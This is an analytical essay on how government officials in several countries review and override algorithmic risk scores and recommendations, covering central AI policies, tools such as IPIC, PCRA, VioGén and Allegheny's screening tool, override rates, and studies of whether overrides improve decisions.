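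Reclassification can be proper if an agency was too cautious the first time. But it also removes the duties to train operators and provide suitable oversight, even though the official's screen may look the same. Agencies do not always classify well. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses in September 2026.

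Whether a hiring tool counts as high-impact depends on how the definition is applied. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among its presumed high-impact uses. But in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. An agency may believe this condition is met because a manager makes the final decision, but that belief is wrong if the manager accepts nearly every ranking. Canada's scope guide avoids the problem by covering a tool that filters résumés, however much weight the manager gives it.

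M-25-21 also does not require agencies to record overrides. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that agencies' use of AI does not automatically create federal records and that no single approach to preserving AI-related material fits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Other law requires agencies to document many of their decisions. But to judge whether officials improved on a tool's recommendations, a later reviewer needs both the recommendation and the decision, and federal AI policy largely lets each agency decide whether to keep them together.

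The policy also sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, and agencies may not have enough staff to give reviewers that time. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*), though this is one official's view of one department. M-25-21 requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, and even there it doesn't specify how many people an agency needs or how many cases each may handle.

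### Britain after the 2020 warning

The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the prime minister on ethics, warned early that practical guidance was lacking. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) found three sets of ethical principles for public bodies using AI. Public bodies could be unsure how these fitted together and which to follow. The committee asked the government to clarify the principles and wanted public services to train staff continuously, assign responsibility clearly and tell people how to appeal. It did not think AI needed its own regulator.

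The Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making, published in 2021, gave departments seven points to work through, including testing for unintended outcomes and making clear who is responsible. It covers tools that assist officials as well as those that decide alone. The transparency standard followed later that year. The government has since replaced the Data Ethics Framework, one of the three original sets of principles, with a Data and AI Ethics Framework, which helps project teams consider issues such as fairness and accountability.

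The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) comes closest to addressing overriding. One of its ten principles is to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". It says that people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and that teams should plan how a person can intervene. When a service such as a chatbot responds too quickly for anyone to review each answer, the playbook says the team has to rely on testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards. This is sensible advice for someone designing a service, but it doesn't tell a benefits officer who has to validate a high-risk decision what would make that decision invalid.

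These documents therefore partly address the committee's complaint about practical guidance. They help project teams buy, test and document a tool, but offer much less to the officials who use it. Most are advice that departments can decline to follow. The transparency record is compulsory, but it is meant to inform the public about a tool, not to instruct staff.

### Australia and New Zealand

At the time of Green's survey, Australia's Human Rights Commission had proposed "appropriate human oversight and intervention" for algorithmic decisions, and the New Zealand government had written in reports about the need to "retain" and "preserve" human oversight. Australia has since adopted a binding Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, whose second version took effect in December 2025. It requires most federal agencies to name accountable officials, keep an internal register of AI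 uses, assess the impact of the riskier uses and train staff. These requirements cover how agencies manage AI, and the policy leaves each agency to decide how its officials should treat an algorithm's recommendation.

New Zealand relies on the voluntary Algorithm Charter of 2020 and a non-binding 2025 framework for AI in the public service. Agencies that signed the charter promise to retain human oversight by naming a contact for public inquiries, offering a channel for challenging decisions, and explaining what part people play in decisions that algorithms inform. These measures serve people outside the agency. An agency could keep all three promises even if its officials accepted every recommendation without reading it, as long as it explained this honestly.

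### The five countries compared

The table gives the main points of each country's central policy. The Canadian entries follow the 2024 draft of the amendments.

| | Canada | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | About 97 federal institutions | Federal executive agencies | Mainly central government teams | Most federal agencies | Agencies that signed the charter |
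| Does it bind them? | Yes | Yes, with waivers | Mostly advice; the transparency record is compulsory | Yes | No |
| Must a person decide? | At Levels III and IV | No; oversight must be "suitable" | People should validate high-risk decisions | No general rule | No |
| Is there an override criterion? | No; officers review "accuracy and appropriateness" | No | No | No | No |
| What must agencies record? | Overrides, complaints and unexpected effects | Impact assessments and waivers, but not overrides | How people review the tool's output | AI uses, in an internal register | No record of overrides |
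| Is training required? | Yes, for everyone who uses a tool or decides with it | Yes, for operators of high-impact AI | Recommended | Yes | Not by the charter |
| Is there a minimum time for review? | No | No | No | No | No |

### Is guidance what officials lack?

All five countries now give officials some guidance on using algorithmic tools, though critics sometimes claim there is none. For example, a Canadian department building a work-permit tool can find out how to score its risk, whom to consult, who must approve it, what to tell applicants and how to train the officers. But none of the central policies specifies what should count as a good enough reason for an officer to reject a recommendation.

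A detailed list of grounds for overriding probably doesn't belong in a central policy. The same Canadian directive covers fraud detection, drug approval and recruitment, and a reason for departing from a tool in one of these fields may be useless in another. This variety is a weaker argument against a general test, since English sentencing law uses a very broad one for everything from theft to murder. A central policy could still require each department to write a criterion for its own tool. Canada already makes departments define the human involvement, and OMB makes agencies state in writing what each high-impact tool is for. Either government could also require them to state the grounds on which officials should depart from the tool.

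The Canadian draft's test of "accuracy and appropriateness" is about as vague as the sentencing test, "contrary to the interests of justice", but appeal rulings gradually make the sentencing test more specific. The draft does not require departments to tell officers which overrides turned out to be well founded, so the officer who handles the next nurse's application may learn nothing from the last one.

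Officials may have a criterion for overriding even if central policy doesn't provide one. A department, a county or the company that built the tool may have supplied it in a manual, a training course or the software itself, for example by making an officer choose a reason from a menu before overriding. In the United States, this local material matters most where the federal memo does not apply, including in the counties and state courts that use the best-known risk tools.

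## What do the instructions for particular tools say, and how often do officials override?

The people who write the instructions for a single tool know what it predicts, what data it lacks and who will use it, so they can say much more about overriding it than the writers of a central policy can, and some do. US federal probation officers have a list of circumstances that justify changing a person's risk level. British immigration staff may reject a recommendation whenever they consider the proposed action inappropriate. The tools also differ in how much work it takes to override them, and officials with full caseloads may notice that more than the wording of the manual.

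### Two immigration tools at the Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which suggests which case staff should work on next and what action they should consider. The ministry explained the tool to the regulator, the ICO, during a freedom of information dispute that the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) settled. IPIC applies fixed "business rules", each of which picks out records that meet certain conditions and proposes an action for them. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff then see a list in order of priority. Staff accept a recommendation if the proposed action is appropriate and reject it if it isn't.

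The only test in the ministry's account is whether a suggested action is "appropriate". Suppose IPIC suggests that a caseworker start arranging the removal of a man whose visa has expired, and the file contains a recent letter about his cancer treatment. The caseworker must decide whether an unverified letter is enough to reject the action, or whether to accept it and leave a colleague to consider the illness later. The user guides may contain more guidance on such cases, but the Home Office released them with parts blacked out. It argued that migrants could use the details to keep their cases low on the list, and the regulator agreed that it could withhold those parts.

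*Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that staff must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Staff also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group, which spent a year requesting the documents, argues that both features push staff towards accepting recommendations.

The argument is stronger for the explanations, which take time to write and which a caseworker with a backlog can avoid by clicking "accept". The longer period for changing a rejection gives a manager more time to press for a different answer, but it also makes a rejection less final, which might reassure a caseworker who is unsure. The explanations are also useful, since a manager who reads them could discover that a business rule keeps picking out the wrong people. But nobody gets comparable information about the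 recommendations that staff accept.

The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations. It told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. That step could catch a mistake, though a caseworker who has just accepted the recommendation may treat it as data entry. Even without a target for acceptances, a target for the number of cases completed could encourage staff to accept recommendations if rejecting them takes longer.

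The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. The Home Office says that IPIC never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail, and only suggests which case to move forward. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens living in Britain could apply to stay after Brexit. Both descriptions could be accurate, because putting someone at the top of a list for deportation may well affect when officials consider the case, even if they still decide the outcome. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the ministry could withhold documents and did not examine how carefully staff review the recommendations.

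The second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, helps caseworkers review the electronic monitoring of people on immigration bail, some of whom have to wear GPS ankle tags. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers both tools. The group says that guidance to caseworkers is unclear and inconsistent, and that "design nudges" encourage them to accept the tools' recommendations with little scrutiny. It also alleges that the Home Office may never have carried out a data protection impact assessment for the monitoring tool. Such an assessment would have been a natural place to say what reviewers should check.

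Privacy International filed the complaint with the regulator on August 18, 2025. The 94-page submission could lead to a ban on unlawful uses of the tools, according to Computer Weekly. In it, the group claims that human review is sometimes so cursory that the decisions are solely automated. The group's page on the case listed no outcome as of May 2026. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, includes IPIC among the AI tools that the Home Office is still trying out or using. The Home Office's replies to the regulator contain no figure for how often staff reject IPIC's recommendations, which would be the most obvious evidence in the dispute over whether they accept them too readily.

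The regulator did reprimand the Home Office on November 25, 2026, but over a different system. Border staff use Helios, a watch-list system introduced in October 2024, to decide whom to stop for further checks. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the previous system as they came up. Helios users could not correct mistakes themselves and had no proper way to report them. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell which record needed fixing. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until October 2025.

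An officer who realized that Helios had mistaken an innocent traveler for someone else could let the traveler through, but the record would stay wrong, and the traveler could face the same checks on the next trip.

### Listed grounds in federal probation

US federal probation officers supervise people who have left prison or received a community sentence. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) estimates how likely each person is to reoffend, and the resulting risk level guides how closely officers supervise them. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) explains that judicial policy lets officers make *policy overrides* of the risk level for listed reasons, which cover people such as sex offenders, persistently violent offenders and those with mental health problems. Officers may also make a *professional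 override* if, after reviewing someone's profile, they judge that the score understates that person's risk.

The professional override comes close to an override criterion. The officer is supposed to compare the person's actual risk of reoffending with the risk that the score implies, but the override doesn't specify how large the gap should be or what evidence the officer needs.

Policy overrides put into effect the judiciary's decision that, for some groups, even a small probability of another offense justifies a lot of supervision. The tool may correctly estimate that a man convicted of a serious sexual offense is unlikely to be arrested again for anything, but the officer still supervises him more closely because another offense of the same kind would do so much harm. An agency could get the same result by writing the category into the tool's own rules. Officers would then not need to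 override the score for this reason, and the override rate would fall.

In the 2016 study, officers changed the risk level in about one case in ten and nearly always raised it. The listed grounds partly explain why, since they all describe people an agency might want to watch more closely. Officers also have a personal reason to be cautious. If an officer lowers someone's level and that person commits a violent crime, the file will show that the officer disregarded the warning. Needless supervision rarely causes a scandal, although it takes time the officer could spend on someone else and gives the supervised person more conditions to break.

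The PCRA has lasted, and the U.S. Courts website still has a page about it that lists research on the tool, including the override study.

### Defaults in Allegheny County and Kentucky

Most of Allegheny County's child-protection scores come with no instruction to take a particular action. But if a family's score falls in the highest band and at least one child is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate. A supervisor can override that default, but the screener who took the call cannot.

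This means a supervisor, who may know how similar calls turned out, also reviews each risky case. But the supervisor didn't hear the caller. If the argument against investigating depends on what a housing officer said last week, the screener has to write it down and persuade the supervisor that it matters, within the short time available for the call. Some screeners will decide that a marginal case isn't worth the trouble. The county may well accept this, since the default applies to the families for whom closing a report is most dangerous.

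*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny's workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. But a score of 12 out of 20 is not a recommendation, so a worker who closes the report has not clearly overridden anything. To count disagreements, the researchers had to treat scores above some cut-off as recommendations to investigate, and a different cut-off would have given a different rate. The figure also covers far more than the cases in which a supervisor lifted the default.

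Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed county workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. How much workers relied on the tool depended on what they knew about the family, what they believed the tool could do, and pressure from the organization. The county states in writing that the tool supports professional judgment, but workers who sense that managers dislike frequent disagreement with the tool may still disagree with it only in the clearest cases.

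A 2011 Kentucky law set a stronger default for judges deciding whether to release people before trial. Defendants whom the state's risk assessment rated as low or moderate risk should normally be released without having to post money bail. A judge who decided otherwise had to give a reason, but a few words about flight risk were enough. The state replaced its original questionnaire with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges departed from the default in roughly two-thirds of cases, and that the law's early effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

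Kentucky's judges, like IPIC's users, had to explain any disagreement with the tool, but they still disagreed most of the time. Judges are used to giving reasons, and in Kentucky the reasons could be very short. They also have no line manager to question each departure, and Kentucky's judges have to win elections, where a crime by a released defendant can badly hurt their chances. The requirement to explain probably matters much more to a junior caseworker than to a judge, so an agency that copies a court's override procedure should not expect the same override rate.

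### Police who can only raise the risk

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when someone reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

The rule reflects a judgment that understating a woman's risk is worse than overstating it. A woman whose risk the software understates may be killed, while one whose risk it overstates receives protection that others need more. Overstating risk also has victims, because police have a limited number of officers to protect people, but those victims are harder to identify. An agency that holds this view can build it into the procedure, as Spain has done, so that officers don't have to weigh the two mistakes in every case.

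The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, so the other 5% includes only cases where they thought it was too low. This makes the 95% figure an unreliable measure of deference, although the audit's critics and admirers both tend to read it as one. If officers thought the level was too high as often as they thought it was too low, they would disagree with the software in about 10% of cases, and the records would still show 5%.

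The 95% agreement also partly reflects officers agreeing with themselves, because VioGén calculates the level from their own answers. An officer who thinks a woman is in great danger may already have answered the doubtful questions in a way that raises the level, and so have less reason to disagree with the result. VioGén is still in use, in a new version that the interior ministry introduced in January 2025.

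### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A counselor asked each person a series of questions and entered the answers into software, which calculated the profile. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could receive. People in the third profile, rated furthest from finding work, could get very little of the ordinary help, such as training or subsidized jobs.

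Counselors could change the profile, but official figures reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) showed that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Researchers who studied the system offered several explanations: counselors had too little time to think about each profile, some feared that a supervisor would question a change, and some believed that the computer was more objective than they were.

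It's hard to believe that a short questionnaire placed more than 99% of people correctly. Counselors could disagree with the software without overriding it, because they conducted the interview. They could rephrase a question, suggest an answer or record a vague reply in the way that produced the profile they wanted, and the file would then show no disagreement. Some applicants also learned which answers led to which profile.

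The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system in 2018 because an act of parliament, not a minister's regulation, should have set out what data the system collected. The government abolished profiling the following year. Neither decision was based on the override rate, although critics had often quoted it.

### Disagreement that leaves no record

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2024), which draws on two years of fieldwork at an American child-welfare agency, describes some caseworkers getting around a tool in the same way. The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment was meant to record what a child needed, but the agency also used it to calculate payments to foster parents. Foster parents willing to take a child with serious difficulties are scarce, and the agency could lose one by offering too little. Some caseworkers therefore adjusted their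 answers until the score produced an adequate payment.

A caseworker who does this has in effect overridden the tool without recording an override. The child may be better off, but the agency now has a record that exaggerates the child's problems, which may mislead a later worker or distort a statistical model fitted to the agency's data. A formal override with the reason "payment too low to keep this placement" would have had the same benefit without the false record, and managers would have learned from enough of these overrides that the payment formula was wrong.

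Saxena and Guha also found that workers did a lot of what they call repair work, the extra effort of restoring processes that the tools had disrupted. Override rates don't measure the time this takes either. The agency expects the same workers to review each output carefully.

Officials are most likely to disagree in this way when they supply the inputs themselves and an open override is slow, risky or impossible. Both are true of VioGén officers who want a lower risk level. Allegheny's screeners don't supply the inputs, because the county's tool takes its data from existing records.

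### The tools side by side

| Tool | Stated grounds for overriding | What an override takes | Override rate | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIC (UK immigration) | The action is not "appropriate" | An explanation, which accepting does not need | Not in the Home Office's published replies | On trial or in use in October 2026 |
| PCRA (US federal probation) | Listed categories, or a score that understates the risk | The officer assigns another level | About 10%, nearly all upward | In use |
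| Allegheny's default to investigate | Left to the supervisor | A supervisor's decision | About a third for all scores, by one method of counting | In use |
| Kentucky's pretrial default | Left to the judge | A stated reason, which can be brief | About two-thirds | New questionnaire since 2013 |
| VioGén (Spanish police) | The risk is higher than the software's level | The officer raises the level; nobody may lower it | About 5% | In use, in a new version |
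| Polish job-center profiles | Left to the counselor | The counselor changes the profile | 0.58% | Abolished in 2019 |

These rates can't be used to rank the tools or the officials, because they count different things. The PCRA's 10% includes policy overrides that involve no disagreement with the score. VioGén's 5% leaves out half of the possible disagreements, and Poland's 0.58% leaves out everything that happened during the interview. Even a perfectly recorded rate for IPIC would combine rejections made for different reasons, since a caseworker might reject a recommendation only because a colleague had dealt with the case the day before.

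### What a low override rate could mean

Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a year and override 50 of them. Suppose also that an expert with plenty of time could tell which recommendations were wrong.

Office A has a good tool and careful staff. Office B has a poor tool, and its staff accept nearly everything it produces without checking it; their few overrides are more or less random. Office C has the same poor tool, but its staff read the files and notice most of the mistakes. They override only in the worst cases because each override requires a two-page form and a conversation with a manager.

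| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff notice | 36 | 10 | 150 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 36 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff let stand | 4 | 190 | 150 |

All three offices have an override rate of 5%, but wrong recommendations that nobody stopped harm four people in Office A and 190 in Office B. The offices also need different remedies. More training might help Office B but would do little for Office C, whose staff already notice three-quarters of the mistakes. Office C should shorten its form instead. Office A probably needs no change, because pressing its staff to override more often would mostly lead them to override sound recommendations.

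A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Kentucky's judges may have known things about defendants that the risk assessment did not include, disliked the policy of releasing people without bail, or simply kept doing what they had always done. Some agencies nevertheless treat a high rate as a warning sign. *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), a guide for American juvenile courts, advised keeping overrides to roughly 15 to 20% of cases, reasoning that a tool overridden more often is no longer guiding staff decisions. It makes sense to open an inquiry when overrides exceed that range, but using it to limit staff would be dangerous, because an official who had used up the month's overrides would have to follow the next bad recommendation.

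### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be for an agency to slip 20 made-up cases into the normal flow of work, each with a clear fault such as a stranger's criminal record in the file. If staff treated these like any other wrong recommendation, Office A would override about 18 of them, Office C five and Office B one. Differences that large would be visible even in a small test. The agency would have to make sure that no decision on a planted case affected a real person. It would also have to include some faults that are harder to spot, because a test with only obvious ones would make every office look better than it is. Allegheny's faulty scores accidentally gave researchers a test of this kind.

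Planted mistakes suit fixed-rule tools and errors in the data. They work less well for risk scores, because one child's outcome can't show that a 30% estimate was wrong. For these tools, the agency can ask some officials to record a decision before they see the score. If they disagree with the tool in 25% of these cases but override it in only 5% once they have seen the score, the score is changing many decisions. That could be good, since the agency bought the tool to change decisions. The 25% also includes inconsistency between officials, so the agency should give some of the same cases to a second official. If the two officials disagree with each other about as often as either disagrees with the tool, the tool's judgments are no more unusual than a colleague's.

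The agency could test whether effort is holding overrides down by dropping the form for half of its teams, chosen at random, for three months. In Office C, overrides in those teams would rise steeply, towards the rate at which staff notice mistakes. In the other two offices, little would change. An easier test is to ask staff in confidence, soon after a decision, whether they agreed with the recommendation they accepted. This works only if staff trust the promise of confidence, and they may not if they fear their manager's reaction to an override.

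Computer logs cost almost nothing to collect. If a file takes at least a minute to read and most acceptances follow within five seconds, staff are usually not reading the file first. A longer gap doesn't show that they read it, because someone can leave a file open without looking at it. Logs have to cover acceptances as well as rejections. The Home Office asks staff to explain only rejections, so its records contain the least information about acceptances, which worry Privacy International most.

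In small offices, the override rate can also vary widely by chance. A team that receives 200 recommendations a year and has a long-run override rate of 5% could easily record anything from about 2% to 9% in a single year. A manager who sees the rate fall from 7% to 4% from one year to the next has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the staff have stopped checking. The same team could work through twenty planted cases in a few days.

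## Do officials' overrides improve decisions?

An office that overrides 5% of its tool's recommendations may be rejecting the worst ones or rejecting good ones. Researchers can tell the difference if they know in advance which recommendations are wrong, or if they can find out what happened to people after the decision. Knowing in advance is easiest in an experiment with invented cases.

### Dutch civil servants and a doubtful prediction

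Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments from the Netherlands in 2023, testing whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction about the teachers' performance, which contradicted other evidence that the participants could see. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group didn't follow the prediction more often than the second in any of the three experiments. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345, all of them civil servants.

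This result doesn't rule out automation bias, because people who trusted algorithms and experts equally, but trusted both too much, would also have shown no difference. The participants also had no backlog to clear. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on a machine's advice, and child-protection hotline workers face a lot of both.

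The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and question it otherwise. An official with this habit could have an ordinary override rate, because extra overrides for one group would offset missing ones for another. The agency would notice only if it compared override rates by group.

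The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, or they may have guessed what the experiment was testing. Agency staff in countries without such a scandal may not do as well.

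People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a disease, where a careful person could in principle find the right answer at the time, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do. A risk score is a forecast, so aversion may be at least as common among officials as excessive trust. A hotline worker who acts on a 30% risk and later learns that the child was never in danger may decide that the tool is unreliable, although about seven in ten such cases should turn out that way.

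### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

For over a year after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete information about families. Most of the scores shown to hotline staff were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. The fault let researchers study how staff responded to wrong scores, which they could not ethically have shown staff on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions on 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which staff had been free to choose.

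Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15 out of 20, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Very high scores triggered a "mandatory" label, which meant the county's default was to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label, compared with 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

The staff may have made these decisions without ever suspecting an error in the software. A worker who found the call and the file alarming would have sent an investigator whatever the score was. Workers who ignored the tool entirely would have produced much the same pattern, because the correct score reflects risks they could see for themselves.

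Staff did not disregard the score entirely, though. Before the county had the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They also investigated fewer low-risk cases, and the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. The most plausible explanation is that the score influenced staff without replacing their own judgment.

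Their extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. When staff investigated a family whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, the county went on to provide services in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for other families with displayed scores in that range. The staff did less well with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores, so some families may have been investigated because of a database fault.

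*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offers some reasons for the staff's success. They could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information even when the tool had miscounted it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading raw files. The screen showed a score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged staff from looking at the records. Many of the county's screeners may now lack experience of working without the tool, since anyone hired after the summer of 2016 has always had a score.

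### The outcomes nobody sees

Faults like the one in Allegheny's tool are useful for studying overrides because researchers know which scores were wrong. Researchers normally have to judge overrides by their results, and in most official decisions some of the results are missing.

Suppose a tool would release 80 of 100 defendants before trial. A judge also releases 80, but detains ten whom the tool would release and releases ten whom it would detain. Of the 70 defendants whom both would release, seven miss a court date or commit a new offense, as do three of the ten whom only the judge would release. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judge releases is therefore 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

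Calculating the tool's rate requires knowing how many of the ten people the judge detained would have misbehaved if released. Nobody can observe this, because people in jail can't miss court.

| Of the ten whom only the tool would release, how many would have misbehaved? | Tool's misconduct rate | Effect of the judge's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 80, or 10% | 2.5 points worse |
| 3 | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | None |
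| 5 | 12 of 80, or 15% | 2.5 points better |

The judge's records are the same in every row. An agency that reviews only the people it released will see three failures among the judge's ten lenient overrides and may blame the judge, but it will never see what the ten strict overrides prevented.

Child protection has a similar problem. If nobody visits a family, the agency may never learn that the child was harmed. A visit may prevent the harm that the tool predicted, and a sound decision to investigate will then look like a false alarm.

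Officials may also override for reasons the score doesn't measure, and if we judge them against the score, we count a difference in aims as a mistake. A judge who thinks the tool is too cautious will release more people and see more misconduct, but may still rank defendants by risk as well as the tool does. A caseworker may leave a high-risk family alone because an investigator visited last month and another visit would add nothing.

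### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with both difficulties in a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so the judges and the tool are supposed to have the same aim. To allow for differences in strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

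*effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate if it released the same share of defendants*

A positive number means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero.

To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers used the fact that cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges release many defendants whom a strict judge would detain, and what those defendants do afterwards is on record. By following the trend from the strictest judges to the most lenient, the researchers estimated how often defendants with a given range of scores would misbehave if all of them were released. This method assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, which nobody can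 check directly, but several other ways of making the estimate gave similar results. Without random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

In a study of pretrial release decisions made between 2016 and early 2020, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithmic tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people who missed court or were arrested for every 1,000 released. The journal version of the study, which Angelova and colleagues published in 2025, has the same headline results.

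An agency would have trouble picking out the skilled judges in advance. They resembled their colleagues in age and other demographics, political affiliation, years of experience and how often they overrode the tool. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The skilled judges seem to have differed from the less skilled ones in how they used information that the tool didn't have. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race than the skilled judges did, while the skilled judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse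 and what a defendant could afford to pay.

Judges may also have aims that the law doesn't allow for. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An election doesn't change what judges know about defendants, so that knowledge is unlikely to explain the shift. A simpler explanation is that the judges wanted to avoid a scandal before the vote.

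### Lenient advice in Kentucky

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated how much judges weakened Kentucky's reform by often departing from its default of release without money bail. The share of defendants released rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share released without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the first months, but that this effect wore off.

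These figures show that overrides reduced the law's effect, but whether the overrides were wrong depends on what the detained defendants would have done if released, which the figures don't measure.

Later research found that the tool did influence Kentucky's judges, who had seemed to ignore it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that judges have less to fear from a release that goes badly if they were following official advice. If that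 is right, officials follow some recommendations because doing so protects them, whether or not they find the advice convincing.

Albright also found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In an earlier 2019 version of the research, Albright attributed a growing racial gap in detention partly to this pattern and partly to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more closely.

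This looks like selective adherence in real decisions, though two people with the same score may pose different risks, and judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out. Overrides also don't always widen racial gaps. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the decisions of Allegheny's hotline workers had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced. An agency therefore has to measure how its own officials' overrides affect different groups, because research from elsewhere could suggest either that overrides widen disparities or that they narrow them.

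### A trial with one judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports preliminary results from a trial that randomized whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky also adopted. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though it may have made them more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. It didn't substantially change racial differences in the decisions.

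In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) used a method for comparing the decisions of a judge alone, a judge with a tool, and the tool alone. They found that the tool's recommendations did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate.

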